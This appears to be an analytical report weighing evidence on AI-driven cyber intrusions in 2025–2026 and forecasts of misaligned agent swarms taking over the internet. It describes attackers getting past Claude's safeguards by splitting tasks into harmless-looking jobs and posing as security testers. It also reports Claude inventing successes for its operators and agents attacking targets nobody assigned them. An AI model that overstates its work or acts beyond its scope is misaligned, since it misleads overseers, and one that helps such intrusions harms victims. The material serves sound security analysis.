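Anthropic has given different impressions of who was in charge of the operation. In August, it wrote that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*). But three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said that the attacker began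 with compromised VPNs and that humans "remained very much in the loop".

Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude worked on every stage while a person directed it. The later description makes the case weaker evidence that Claude can break into a network, because the attacker already had VPN access.

### The espionage campaign known as GTG-1002

The November report covers a different attacker. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations.

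The group had built an agentic offensive framework, which is software that connects a language model to hacking tools and runs them with little human input. The framework split each attack into small jobs for separate Claude agents, and each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic says they used Claude Code but does not name the model version.

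A person began each attack by entering a target, and Claude then searched the target's systems for flaws. In Anthropic's example, Claude found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, wrote an exploit for it and reported back. After a person reviewed the report and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and began exploring the internal network. Claude worked for one to four hours, and the person spent two to ten minutes.

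People also decided whether Claude could use stolen credentials to move to other machines, whether it could enter particularly sensitive systems, and what data to take. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours logging in with stolen credentials, copying password hashes and account details, creating a hidden account for later use, and sorting the data by its value to a spy. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to export.

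Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* says the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but that is the number it targeted. At one technology company, Claude searched databases for proprietary information. Elsewhere it took user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. Anthropic says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, but doesn't name them or say how much data they lost. The attackers seem to have passed their access to other teams afterwards.

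Claude often overstated its results to its operators. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

### What the 80–90% figure counts

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work independently. Most headlines used this figure, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of how independent Claude was.

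Suppose an intrusion into Pellow Tiles takes 100 commands, all issued by an agent, and four approvals from a person. The agent performs about 96% of the actions, but without the approvals it would have taken no data. Now suppose the agent needs no help, but the person types half the commands out of habit. The agent's share falls to about half. The percentage describes how people and software divided the work in a particular intrusion. Measuring the agent's independence would require removing the person and counting how often the agent still reached the data, as AISI does on its ranges.

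It is also unclear what the 80–90% is a percentage of. Anthropic gives Claude's share as a proportion of "tactical work" and the humans' 10–20% as a proportion of "total effort", treating the two as equivalent. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Anthropic's Logan Graham described the figure as a share of the human tasks needed for an effective attack, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. If the work is measured by time instead, the human share in Anthropic's two worked examples is about 1% to 14%, which would put Claude's at 86% to 99%.

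The estimate is based on the volume and speed of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak, the campaign ran several operations per second, too fast for a person to approve each one. But ordinary scanning programs are also fast, so speed is poor evidence that the software was making good decisions.

The figure probably also leaves out the most difficult human work. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, but added that "you still need a human operator". The usage logs fit this account, because the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, while an agent that needed no operator could have kept running.

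Anthropic reported the human role in some detail, but its summary also calls the campaign "largely executed without human intervention". A House Committee on Homeland Security press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), gave a better description, "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

### What the critics said, and what later evidence did to their case

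Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Their most practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that investigators usually include them in their reports. One consultant summed up Anthropic's report as "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

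Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had agreements to exchange such information. That may have helped those organisations, but it didn't let the public check the account. MITRE ATT&CK now lists the campaign and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group, but its entry follows Anthropic's description so closely that it adds little independent support.

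Critics also distrusted the report because Anthropic was writing about its own product. The researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff". Anthropic did stand to gain, since an impressive attack advertises the model and the report recommends AI for defence. But it also had to admit that attackers had tricked their way past its safeguards and that Claude had made things up, which is bad publicity. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the report's grander phrases than to doubt that the campaign happened.

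A third group of critics said the attack was nothing new. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools that defenders already knew how to detect. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people using traditional methods might have done better. Nobody can answer the second question, because no comparable human team attacked the same 30 organisations. A low success rate is also easier to accept when each attempt takes only minutes of an operator's time.

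Anthropic did not dispute that the tools were ordinary, but argued that the danger came from combining them, because a group that can do this no longer needs many experts or new techniques. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". I think this is the best criticism because it addresses what AI added rather than Anthropic's motives.

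Critics also questioned whether an AI model could do this at all. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else got refusals and nonsense. But the 90% figure was Claude's share of the work, and Claude gave the attackers plenty of nonsense too. Ars Technica reported that automating a long chain of tasks with so little human involvement "remains elusive".

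Later events have weakened that general doubt. Within five months, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones without human help, and the Hugging Face intrusion and the Zero Energy results followed later in 2026. These results involve newer models, so they can't confirm what Claude did in September 2025, but they leave little reason to think the campaign was technically impossible.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) offers some support from outside Anthropic. It describes a suspected Chinese group that used two agentic offensive frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a record of the target's systems and chose which tool to run next, while the other searched for flaws and checked them. Google doesn't report that either target was breached. This makes it more believable that such groups use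 AI agents on real targets, but it isn't evidence for or against the 80–90% estimate.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen. Later cases make that explanation less necessary, since state hackers may simply use the best tool they can get. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a group resembling the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard had used Claude at nearly every stage of its operations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

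Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the September report included indicators of compromise. The report gave no overall figures for misuse. Anthropic says that AI directly executed or coordinated most of the operations it describes. But *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose the most notable and novel cases, so "most" doesn't apply to misuse in general. Anthropic had answered its critics about publishing evidence, but only for later attacks, and outsiders still can't verify the details of GTG-1002.

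### Six hundred firewalls with weak passwords

The attack closest to literally breaking through firewalls needed much less skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, an average of about 15 firewalls a day.

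Administrators usually control a firewall through a management page, which should not be open to the public. The owners of these firewalls had left the page open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second proof of identity. The attacker searched for such pages and tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software. If Pellow had left its management page exposed in the same way, its firewall would have accepted the intruder as an administrator, able to read or change every rule.

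The firewalls also held information that could help the attacker go further into the networks. The attacker copied each device's configuration, which contained VPN passwords in recoverable form, administrators' credentials, a map of the network and the rules governing traffic inside it. They could then log in through the VPN as an employee would. At several organisations, they took over Active Directory and extracted the complete set of account credentials. They also targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often do this to stop victims restoring their files, but AWS doesn't report that the attacker locked any files.

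The attacker did badly against anything more difficult. Their notes record that they repeatedly failed because victims had patched a service, closed a port or were running a version without the flaw. They described one victim's main systems as "well-protected" and usually moved on to easier targets. AWS calls such environments hardened, though the controls it mentions here are quite basic. It concludes that the attacker could not debug a failed exploit or find another approach when a standard one didn't work.

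AWS could see all this because the attacker had left plans, code and victims' data on a public server. The case is therefore unusually well documented, and the attacker's notes are more convincing because they include failures. They show that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and generate commands. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, with working credentials, and asked how to reach more machines. AWS doesn't name the models or explain how the attacker dealt with their safeguards.

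In AWS's account, too, a person ran the attack. The attacker used AI mostly for programming and advice, and got stuck when conditions differed from the plan. The case is therefore weak evidence about autonomous intrusion, but it is better evidence about uplift than GTG-1002, because AWS had enough material to judge the attacker's own skill.

It is harder to say how much AI helped the attacker. AWS thinks an operation on this scale would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. But criminals were guessing passwords automatically long before language models, so AI may have contributed less to breaking into the 600 firewalls than to what the attacker did afterwards. The number of victims is also uncertain because some organisations owned several of the firewalls. AWS doesn't say how many victims lost data.

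Pellow could defend itself cheaply by closing the management page to the internet and requiring a second proof of identity. It wouldn't need to know whether the intruder uses AI to take either step.

### A zero-day that AI probably helped to develop

The FortiGate attacker could not develop exploits, but another group of criminals seems to have used AI to develop one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes several criminals who were planning to attack many organisations at once and had a script that exploited a zero-day in a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. The flaw let an intruder skip two-factor authentication, which the FortiGate owners had not required.

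The intruder still needed a valid username and password, so at Pellow the exploit would have helped someone who had already tricked an administrator into revealing a password, but not a complete outsider. The flaw was a logic error in which the program accepted something it should have checked. Google says that language models are good at spotting such errors, while older automated tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data.

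Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It did not see the criminals' conversations with a model, and it doesn't believe that they used its own model, Gemini. It relied on the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

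Google told the software's developers about the flaw, and they have released a fix. Google says its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably also hindered it. Google reports no victims, so the case is evidence of what criminals can prepare with AI rather than of a successful intrusion. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* suggests that there were probably earlier exploits of this kind that nobody has found.

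### Who made the decisions

Knowing who chose the target, the way in and the data to take gives a better idea of an agent's independence than a percentage does. The Hugging Face intrusion is included for comparison.

| Case | Who chose the target | Who found the way in | Who decided what to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, summer 2025 | A person set priorities, and Claude's scans found candidates | Claude and the person, partly through compromised VPNs | Claude, under the person's direction |
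| GTG-1002, September 2025 | People | Claude, with a person approving each attack | Claude sorted the data, and people approved the final selection |
| FortiGate, January–February 2026 | The attacker, by scanning for any exposed device | The attacker, using scripts that AI helped to write | Apparently the attacker, with AI advice |
| Zero-day, disclosed May 2026 | People | Probably people and an AI model together | No known theft |
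| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents | Agents | Agents |

The entries for the extortion case are the least certain, because Anthropic described the division of work in two ways. The FortiGate campaign reached equipment at far more organisations than GTG-1002 did, although its AI seems to have acted less independently. An attacker who only wants easy victims can benefit a lot from AI even if it makes no decisions.

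Human approval in these cases doesn't prove that the models needed it to continue. GTG-1002's operators had good reason to check Claude's work because it invented results and a careless move could have exposed the operators. The approvals may not have slowed them down much. Ars Technica quotes Anthropic's estimate of four to six critical human decisions per campaign. If an intrusion needed five approvals of ten minutes each, one person could handle nine intrusions in an eight-hour day, not counting the time spent building the framework or checking false claims.

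The attackers also did not use the most capable models. In the hacking cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, they used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no misuse of its Mythos-class models. The most striking laboratory results of 2026 came from Mythos Preview and the Astra models.

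## The ARTEX campaigns of late 2026

GTG-1002's operators had to build their own agentic offensive framework, which was probably the hardest part of their campaign. Attackers have not had to do this since July 2026, when a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an open-source framework for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, warns that attackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, healthcare providers and many other organisations. Most of these attackers do not seem to have run it on frontier models.

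### What ARTEX is and which models attackers used

*ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how an operator gives the framework a target and a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX breaks the goal into tasks for several agents, which run existing security tools, read the results and decide what to try next. The operator can watch and step in.

ARTEX relies entirely on other developers' AI models, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. The FBI reports that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' installations, particularly DeepSeek's Flash models. It attributes their popularity to a good balance of ability and price, and to a lack of visible safeguards when an attacker describes the job as security testing.

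Much of the evidence from these campaigns therefore concerns models behind the frontier. If ARTEX failed against a well-defended company, GPT-6.2 Astra might still succeed. ARTEX's successes are more informative because they show that attackers could get into many real organisations without using the best models or getting around a frontier developer's safeguards.

Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition still circulate. Autumn-27 could not recall software that other people had already copied, whereas Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts. Shivam reports that in early November the security firm Check Point identified 2,557 machines that had hosted ARTEX's control page, 1,608 of which were still open to the internet. The number of attackers could be higher or lower, because some of the machines may belong to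 legitimate testers, one attacker can run several, and a search of the public internet misses installations on private networks.

### Data theft in South Korea

The clearest case of stolen personal data comes from South Korea, where attackers took information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) names the targets as Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks, and says a Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with agents in Claude Code. The case is an exception to the pattern of attackers using cheap Chinese models, although the article does not say which version of Claude the attacker used or what happened to its safeguards.

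iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China rather than a state group. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) reports that the institutions lacked basic protections such as two-factor authentication. One person with a framework could thus steal a lot of data, but from institutions that were easy to break into.

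A larger theft may have followed the same pattern. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which a gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. That is over a hundred times the FBI's figure for the banks, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one person can have many records.

### The ConnectWise compromise

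ConnectWise sells software to the outside IT firms that many small companies hire. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software. Each customer's administrator must give the service standing permission to read and change this data without anyone logging in. In October, attackers obtained the service's own credential, which worked at every organisation that had given this permission, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026).

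If Pellow Tiles had used Cloud Backup, its firewall could not have helped. The email would have been on Microsoft's servers, and the intruder would have connected as a service Pellow had approved.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, the company's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state, and says ARTEX accelerated it. But iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) noted that ConnectWise had not explained how the attackers got the credential, so an agent may have played no part in obtaining it, which was the most important step.

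The FBI's figure of more than 2,250 downstream tenants, each one organisation's separate Microsoft environment, is best read as a count of attempted sign-ins rather than victims. The FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" these tenants, but The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to them. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) reports that the FBI's Dallas office also wrote of "attempted authentication".

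Huntress, a security firm that monitors small and medium-sized companies, had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 organisations by 16 October. It later found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 organisations, and the attackers had succeeded at more than 300 of them, or roughly 30%. Huntress's 162 can't be divided by Microsoft's 2,250 to get a success rate, because the 162 was an early count and Huntress does not see all of Microsoft's customers.

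Even the 30% is a poor measure of the agents' skill, because a valid credential works wherever a customer has approved the service and fails everywhere else. Huntress also saw a separate wave of attempts on 16 organisations in fields such as national security and trade, which failed mostly because the targets did not use ConnectWise (iTnews).

Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that the attackers took data. Huntress described two environments in which the attackers, after signing in, gave the stolen identity the highest administrator rights and then added new credentials so that they could return. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* quotes Huntress as calling this behaviour "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate".

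Days before the ConnectWise sign-ins, Storm-0940 tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that all of the more than 151,000 attempts failed. The password guessing was the fastest part of the campaign, but the access to hundreds of organisations came from one stolen credential.

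Microsoft's post and the press coverage also give a rate of 2,900 attempts a minute for the ConnectWise sign-ins, but this matches the peak rate of the password guessing and may apply only to that. Huntress saw the stolen credential in use for 2 hours and 21 minutes, with sign-ins a few seconds apart. Spread evenly over that period, 2,250 attempts would average 16 a minute, or about one every four seconds. Microsoft did record a faster burst, but Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* puts it at just over 200 sign-ins in under four minutes.

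### Vapor Panda

Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for an espionage group with links to China. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. The controller ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify.

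The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives both the lowest and highest reported numbers of victims, nine and about 140. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that roughly 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed moderate-confidence evidence of a successful intrusion. The nine are organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after getting in, including installing a backdoor (a hidden way to return).

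The 70% is a proper success rate because the victims and targets come from the same list, but it combines confirmed intrusions with probable ones. Counting only the nine confirmed intrusions among the 200 targets would give 4.5%, which would be far too low because many of the unconfirmed intrusions probably succeeded. The true rate is probably closer to 70% than to 4.5%, though CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and has not published the evidence for each of the 140 cases.

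| Campaign | Targeted, or sign-in attempted | Got in | Confirmed further activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise customers, Microsoft's count | More than 2,250 organisations | No total given | "Multiple" organisations |
| ConnectWise customers, Huntress's count | Almost 1,000 organisations | More than 300 | 2 organisations |
| Storm-0940's password guessing | 327 accounts at 8 organisations | None | None |
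| Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's count | More than 200 organisations | About 140, confirmed or probable | 9 organisations |

In one of the intrusions, the agent got past a firewall without attacking it. The operator gave the agent a 2022 file from a Greek government body's mail server, which contained keys that the body had probably never replaced. The agent used the keys to pose as an administrator and read people's email, where it found settings for the VPN. It combined these with a VPN key from a 2024 leak and reached the internal network. A person had supplied both leaks, and the agent worked out how to use them.

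People directed the other attacks too. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator told the agents, in Chinese, to extract administrators' passwords and to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's protection software. The second instruction suggests that the operator expected the software to interfere.

In a single intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 19 times the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and an agent uses tokens each time it rereads its notes. Still, a low price per token may matter more to an attacker than how efficiently a model uses them.

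### Greater speed, familiar techniques

CISA reported on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It did not give a number. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA concluded that the frameworks let attackers "operate at a greater speed and scale" but do not change the techniques they use or the vulnerabilities they target.

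Microsoft also found that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026). The UK's NCSC lists the usual entry points as default or leaked credentials, misconfigured systems and weaknesses in the interfaces that programs use to exchange data (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*).

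The time Storm-0940 needed seems the hardest figure to reconcile with this. In several cases, Storm-0940 gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model than those most ARTEX users had, took more than five hours in its fastest run on Zero Energy. If weaker models can beat that time, they might seem to be using some new method.

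A better explanation is that the targets were easier. AISI had spent months securing Zero Energy, whereas Storm-0940 could skip any organisation that had not exposed a credential. In an even faster case that Microsoft reported, an agent went from searching public code for secrets to copying data out of a company's cloud store in five minutes. That attack depended on the company having accidentally published a working secret, which even a slow intruder could have used.

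The "under three hours" cases are also among the fastest, and nobody has published an average. The security firm Kaspersky investigated a slower campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, according to Help Net Security. The attackers used a different framework, CyberStrikeAI, and broke in by hand before installing the agent. Getting control of the administrators' accounts then took three to four days.

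CISA's finding therefore stands, but greater speed can change the result of an attack even when the techniques are old. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems points out that an alert may arrive within seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour (Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026)). At Pellow, that system might be the order program. The employee on duty at night might need the manager's permission to turn it off, and a five-minute theft would be over before they reached the manager.

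Scale also matters because agents let attackers closely examine a small company's old web pages and forgotten services with little effort. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, Roth argues, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to simple automated scans. Pellow may have been safe partly because no skilled attacker had examined it closely.

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. But these counts include failed attempts, so a higher rate doesn't always mean more progress. Storm-0940's password guessing shows how little a large number of bad guesses can achieve.

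CISA's finding also doesn't establish who can now use the familiar techniques. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks, which would give them new abilities even if the techniques are old. The published campaigns don't test this claim of uplift well, because Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 had both been active since 2021. The attacks on the South Korean banks might be a better test if investigators could establish what the attacker could do without AI.

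These campaigns also provide some evidence about active defences, which AISI's ranges lacked. ARTEX is noisy and does not try to hide by default, so a company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing it. The FBI describes agents that tried several ways of moving to domain controllers, but protection software on the machines blocked them. This fits GPT-6 Astra's poor evasion score in Irregular's tests, although the models are different. A patient operator could tell the agents to slow down, which could make them harder to notice.

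### How investigators establish that an agent did the work

The best evidence is the attackers' own records, which let investigators tell whether an agent chose a route into a network or followed instructions. CrowdStrike's transcripts from Vapor Panda show what the operator asked for, what the agents planned and when a person stepped in. Check Point read the databases of ten misconfigured ARTEX installations.

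Investigators learn less from traces on a victim's machines. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that ARTEX can leave its name in commands and folders. Such a trace is good evidence that somebody ran the framework, but not of how much the agents decided. Attackers can also change some other signs, such as the network addresses they use.

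Speed is even weaker evidence. Google recorded an ARTEX sequence with 27 events in 23 seconds, which rules out a person typing but not an ordinary program. The ConnectWise sign-ins went through customers in a fixed order, and Huntress concluded from them that the attackers had used "a script working from a target list". Microsoft attributed the campaign to ARTEX, which doesn't contradict Huntress's conclusion, because an agent can write or start a script. But the sign-ins alone would not have shown that an AI was involved. The evidence is stronger when an intruder adapts each attempt to the result of the last one, at a pace no person could sustain.

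Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon used decoys, machines that exist only to attract attackers, to catch agents looking for credentials to commercial AI models. The attackers used stolen credentials to pay for more searching. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon had moderate confidence that the agents were running in ARTEX and could not verify what they claimed to have achieved elsewhere. This caution is sensible, since Claude had invented some of its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign.

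By these standards, the case for AI involvement is strongest for Vapor Panda. It is reasonably good for ConnectWise, though it is unclear how many of the decisions the agents made. Other claims have little public support. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* says that unidentified attackers "apparently" used ARTEX to steal data from three US intelligence agencies, but offers no transcript, trace or named investigator.

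### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an attack on the night of 26 November 2026 and took several services offline as a precaution. It called the attack "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" and said it had no evidence that personal details had been compromised, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued as normal.

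On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. But the government has not named the tools or methods, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating its assessment as a completed forensic finding. The public has not seen the attacker's records, traces of a framework or a description of how the intruder behaved.

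Burnham may well be right. The government can see evidence it has not published, and the NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. A general rise makes AI involvement more likely in any one attack, but doesn't prove it. "Enabled" is also vague. It could describe agents that planned and carried out the attack, or a person who asked a chatbot to write a convincing email.

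The department turned off the services itself, so the disruption does not show that anyone got through its defences either. On the public evidence, this was an attempted intrusion with unconfirmed AI involvement and no known theft of data. Burnham has ordered an expert-led review, which could resolve the uncertainty if the reviewers report what the intruder reached and how investigators identified the AI.

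## Which claims about future systems go beyond this evidence

A claim about AI intrusion can be demonstrated, inferred from a demonstration, or forecast. A demonstrated claim describes what a named model did under known conditions, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An inference extends such a result to existing systems that nobody has tested, as Peter Haigh did when he judged that the newest models could perhaps take over some UK company networks. A forecast also depends on models and defences that don't exist yet, and on decisions nobody has made. People use "could" for both inferences and forecasts, so readers have to work out what each claim assumes.

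Sceptics say forecasts leave out the hard parts of a real attack: getting in, staying unnoticed and keeping the operation going. Mathur reports that AISI accepts the first two are still barriers for an attacker with an Astra model. Others reply that predictions of what models can't do have often been wrong too. Engadget reports that AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would beat Zero Energy.

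That failure is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that a model won't pass some test next year. It is weaker support for forecasts of real attacks, because Zero Energy had no active defenders and the router error let the models skip the outer machines. The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence about whether agents can break in, but the company found the agents and cut off their access within days.

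### A swarm that takes over the internet

The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, but in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm of agents with similar misalignment (a tendency to act against their developers' intentions) could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm might be able to hijack the whole internet by building a "persistent botnet" (a botnet is a network of hijacked machines under one controller), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

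IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quoted this sentence without the words "it's my worry that", which made it sound more like a prediction. Even as a worry, it depends on at least five premises.

| Premise | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large groups of agents will attack outside targets that nobody gave them | One case, in which about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
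| Models will become much more capable within a year | Past trends support this |
| Misalignment will not improve | Mixed. GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring |
| Methods that worked on one company will work across most of the internet | None |
| The swarm can get enough computing power and keep control when people respond | Little. Hugging Face removed the July agents within three days |

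At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Amodei expects faster progress because AI increasingly helps build its successors. But even a sixfold increase would not show that agents could go from one company to the whole internet.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet's diversity "is a defense". Its routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems, so an attacker can't take over all of them by compromising one system. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI could take over the entire internet, but a weaker one to claims of widespread damage, because many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. In the ConnectWise attack, one stolen credential gave access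 to hundreds of organisations. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) notes that in 2024 a faulty update from a single security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, with no attacker involved.

The swarm would also be expensive to run. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little, but agents need a model and a lot of computing power. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calling this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can cut an attacker off, and an attacker with a downloaded model still has to pay for computing. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, attacking a million organisations one by one would cost $168 million. A government could afford that, but a swarm without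 money would have to steal either money or computing power.

Agents may be less constrained than Lee suggests, because they could write an ordinary self-spreading program that hijacks machines without running a model on them. Sabin reports that researchers at Calif, a security start-up, used AI to help build one that could take over accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. But people directed that work, and it covered only one app.

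Some people who take the danger seriously do not defend the prediction of a complete takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that swarms could do "many billions in damage today" by compromising a few widely used software providers. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". A forecast of large-scale damage is therefore easier to defend than a forecast of a takeover, though Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions is still a guess.

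If nothing happens by September 2027, that won't refute Amodei's forecast, because developers may have prevented a misaligned swarm from forming. He argues in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on such choices (Amodei, 2026). A better test would be to run a swarm in an isolated simulation of many unrelated networks while people try to remove it. The forecast would become much more credible if the agents held most of the networks for weeks, and much less credible if defenders kept removing them or the agents got stuck whenever the software changed.

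### Models that copy themselves and survive

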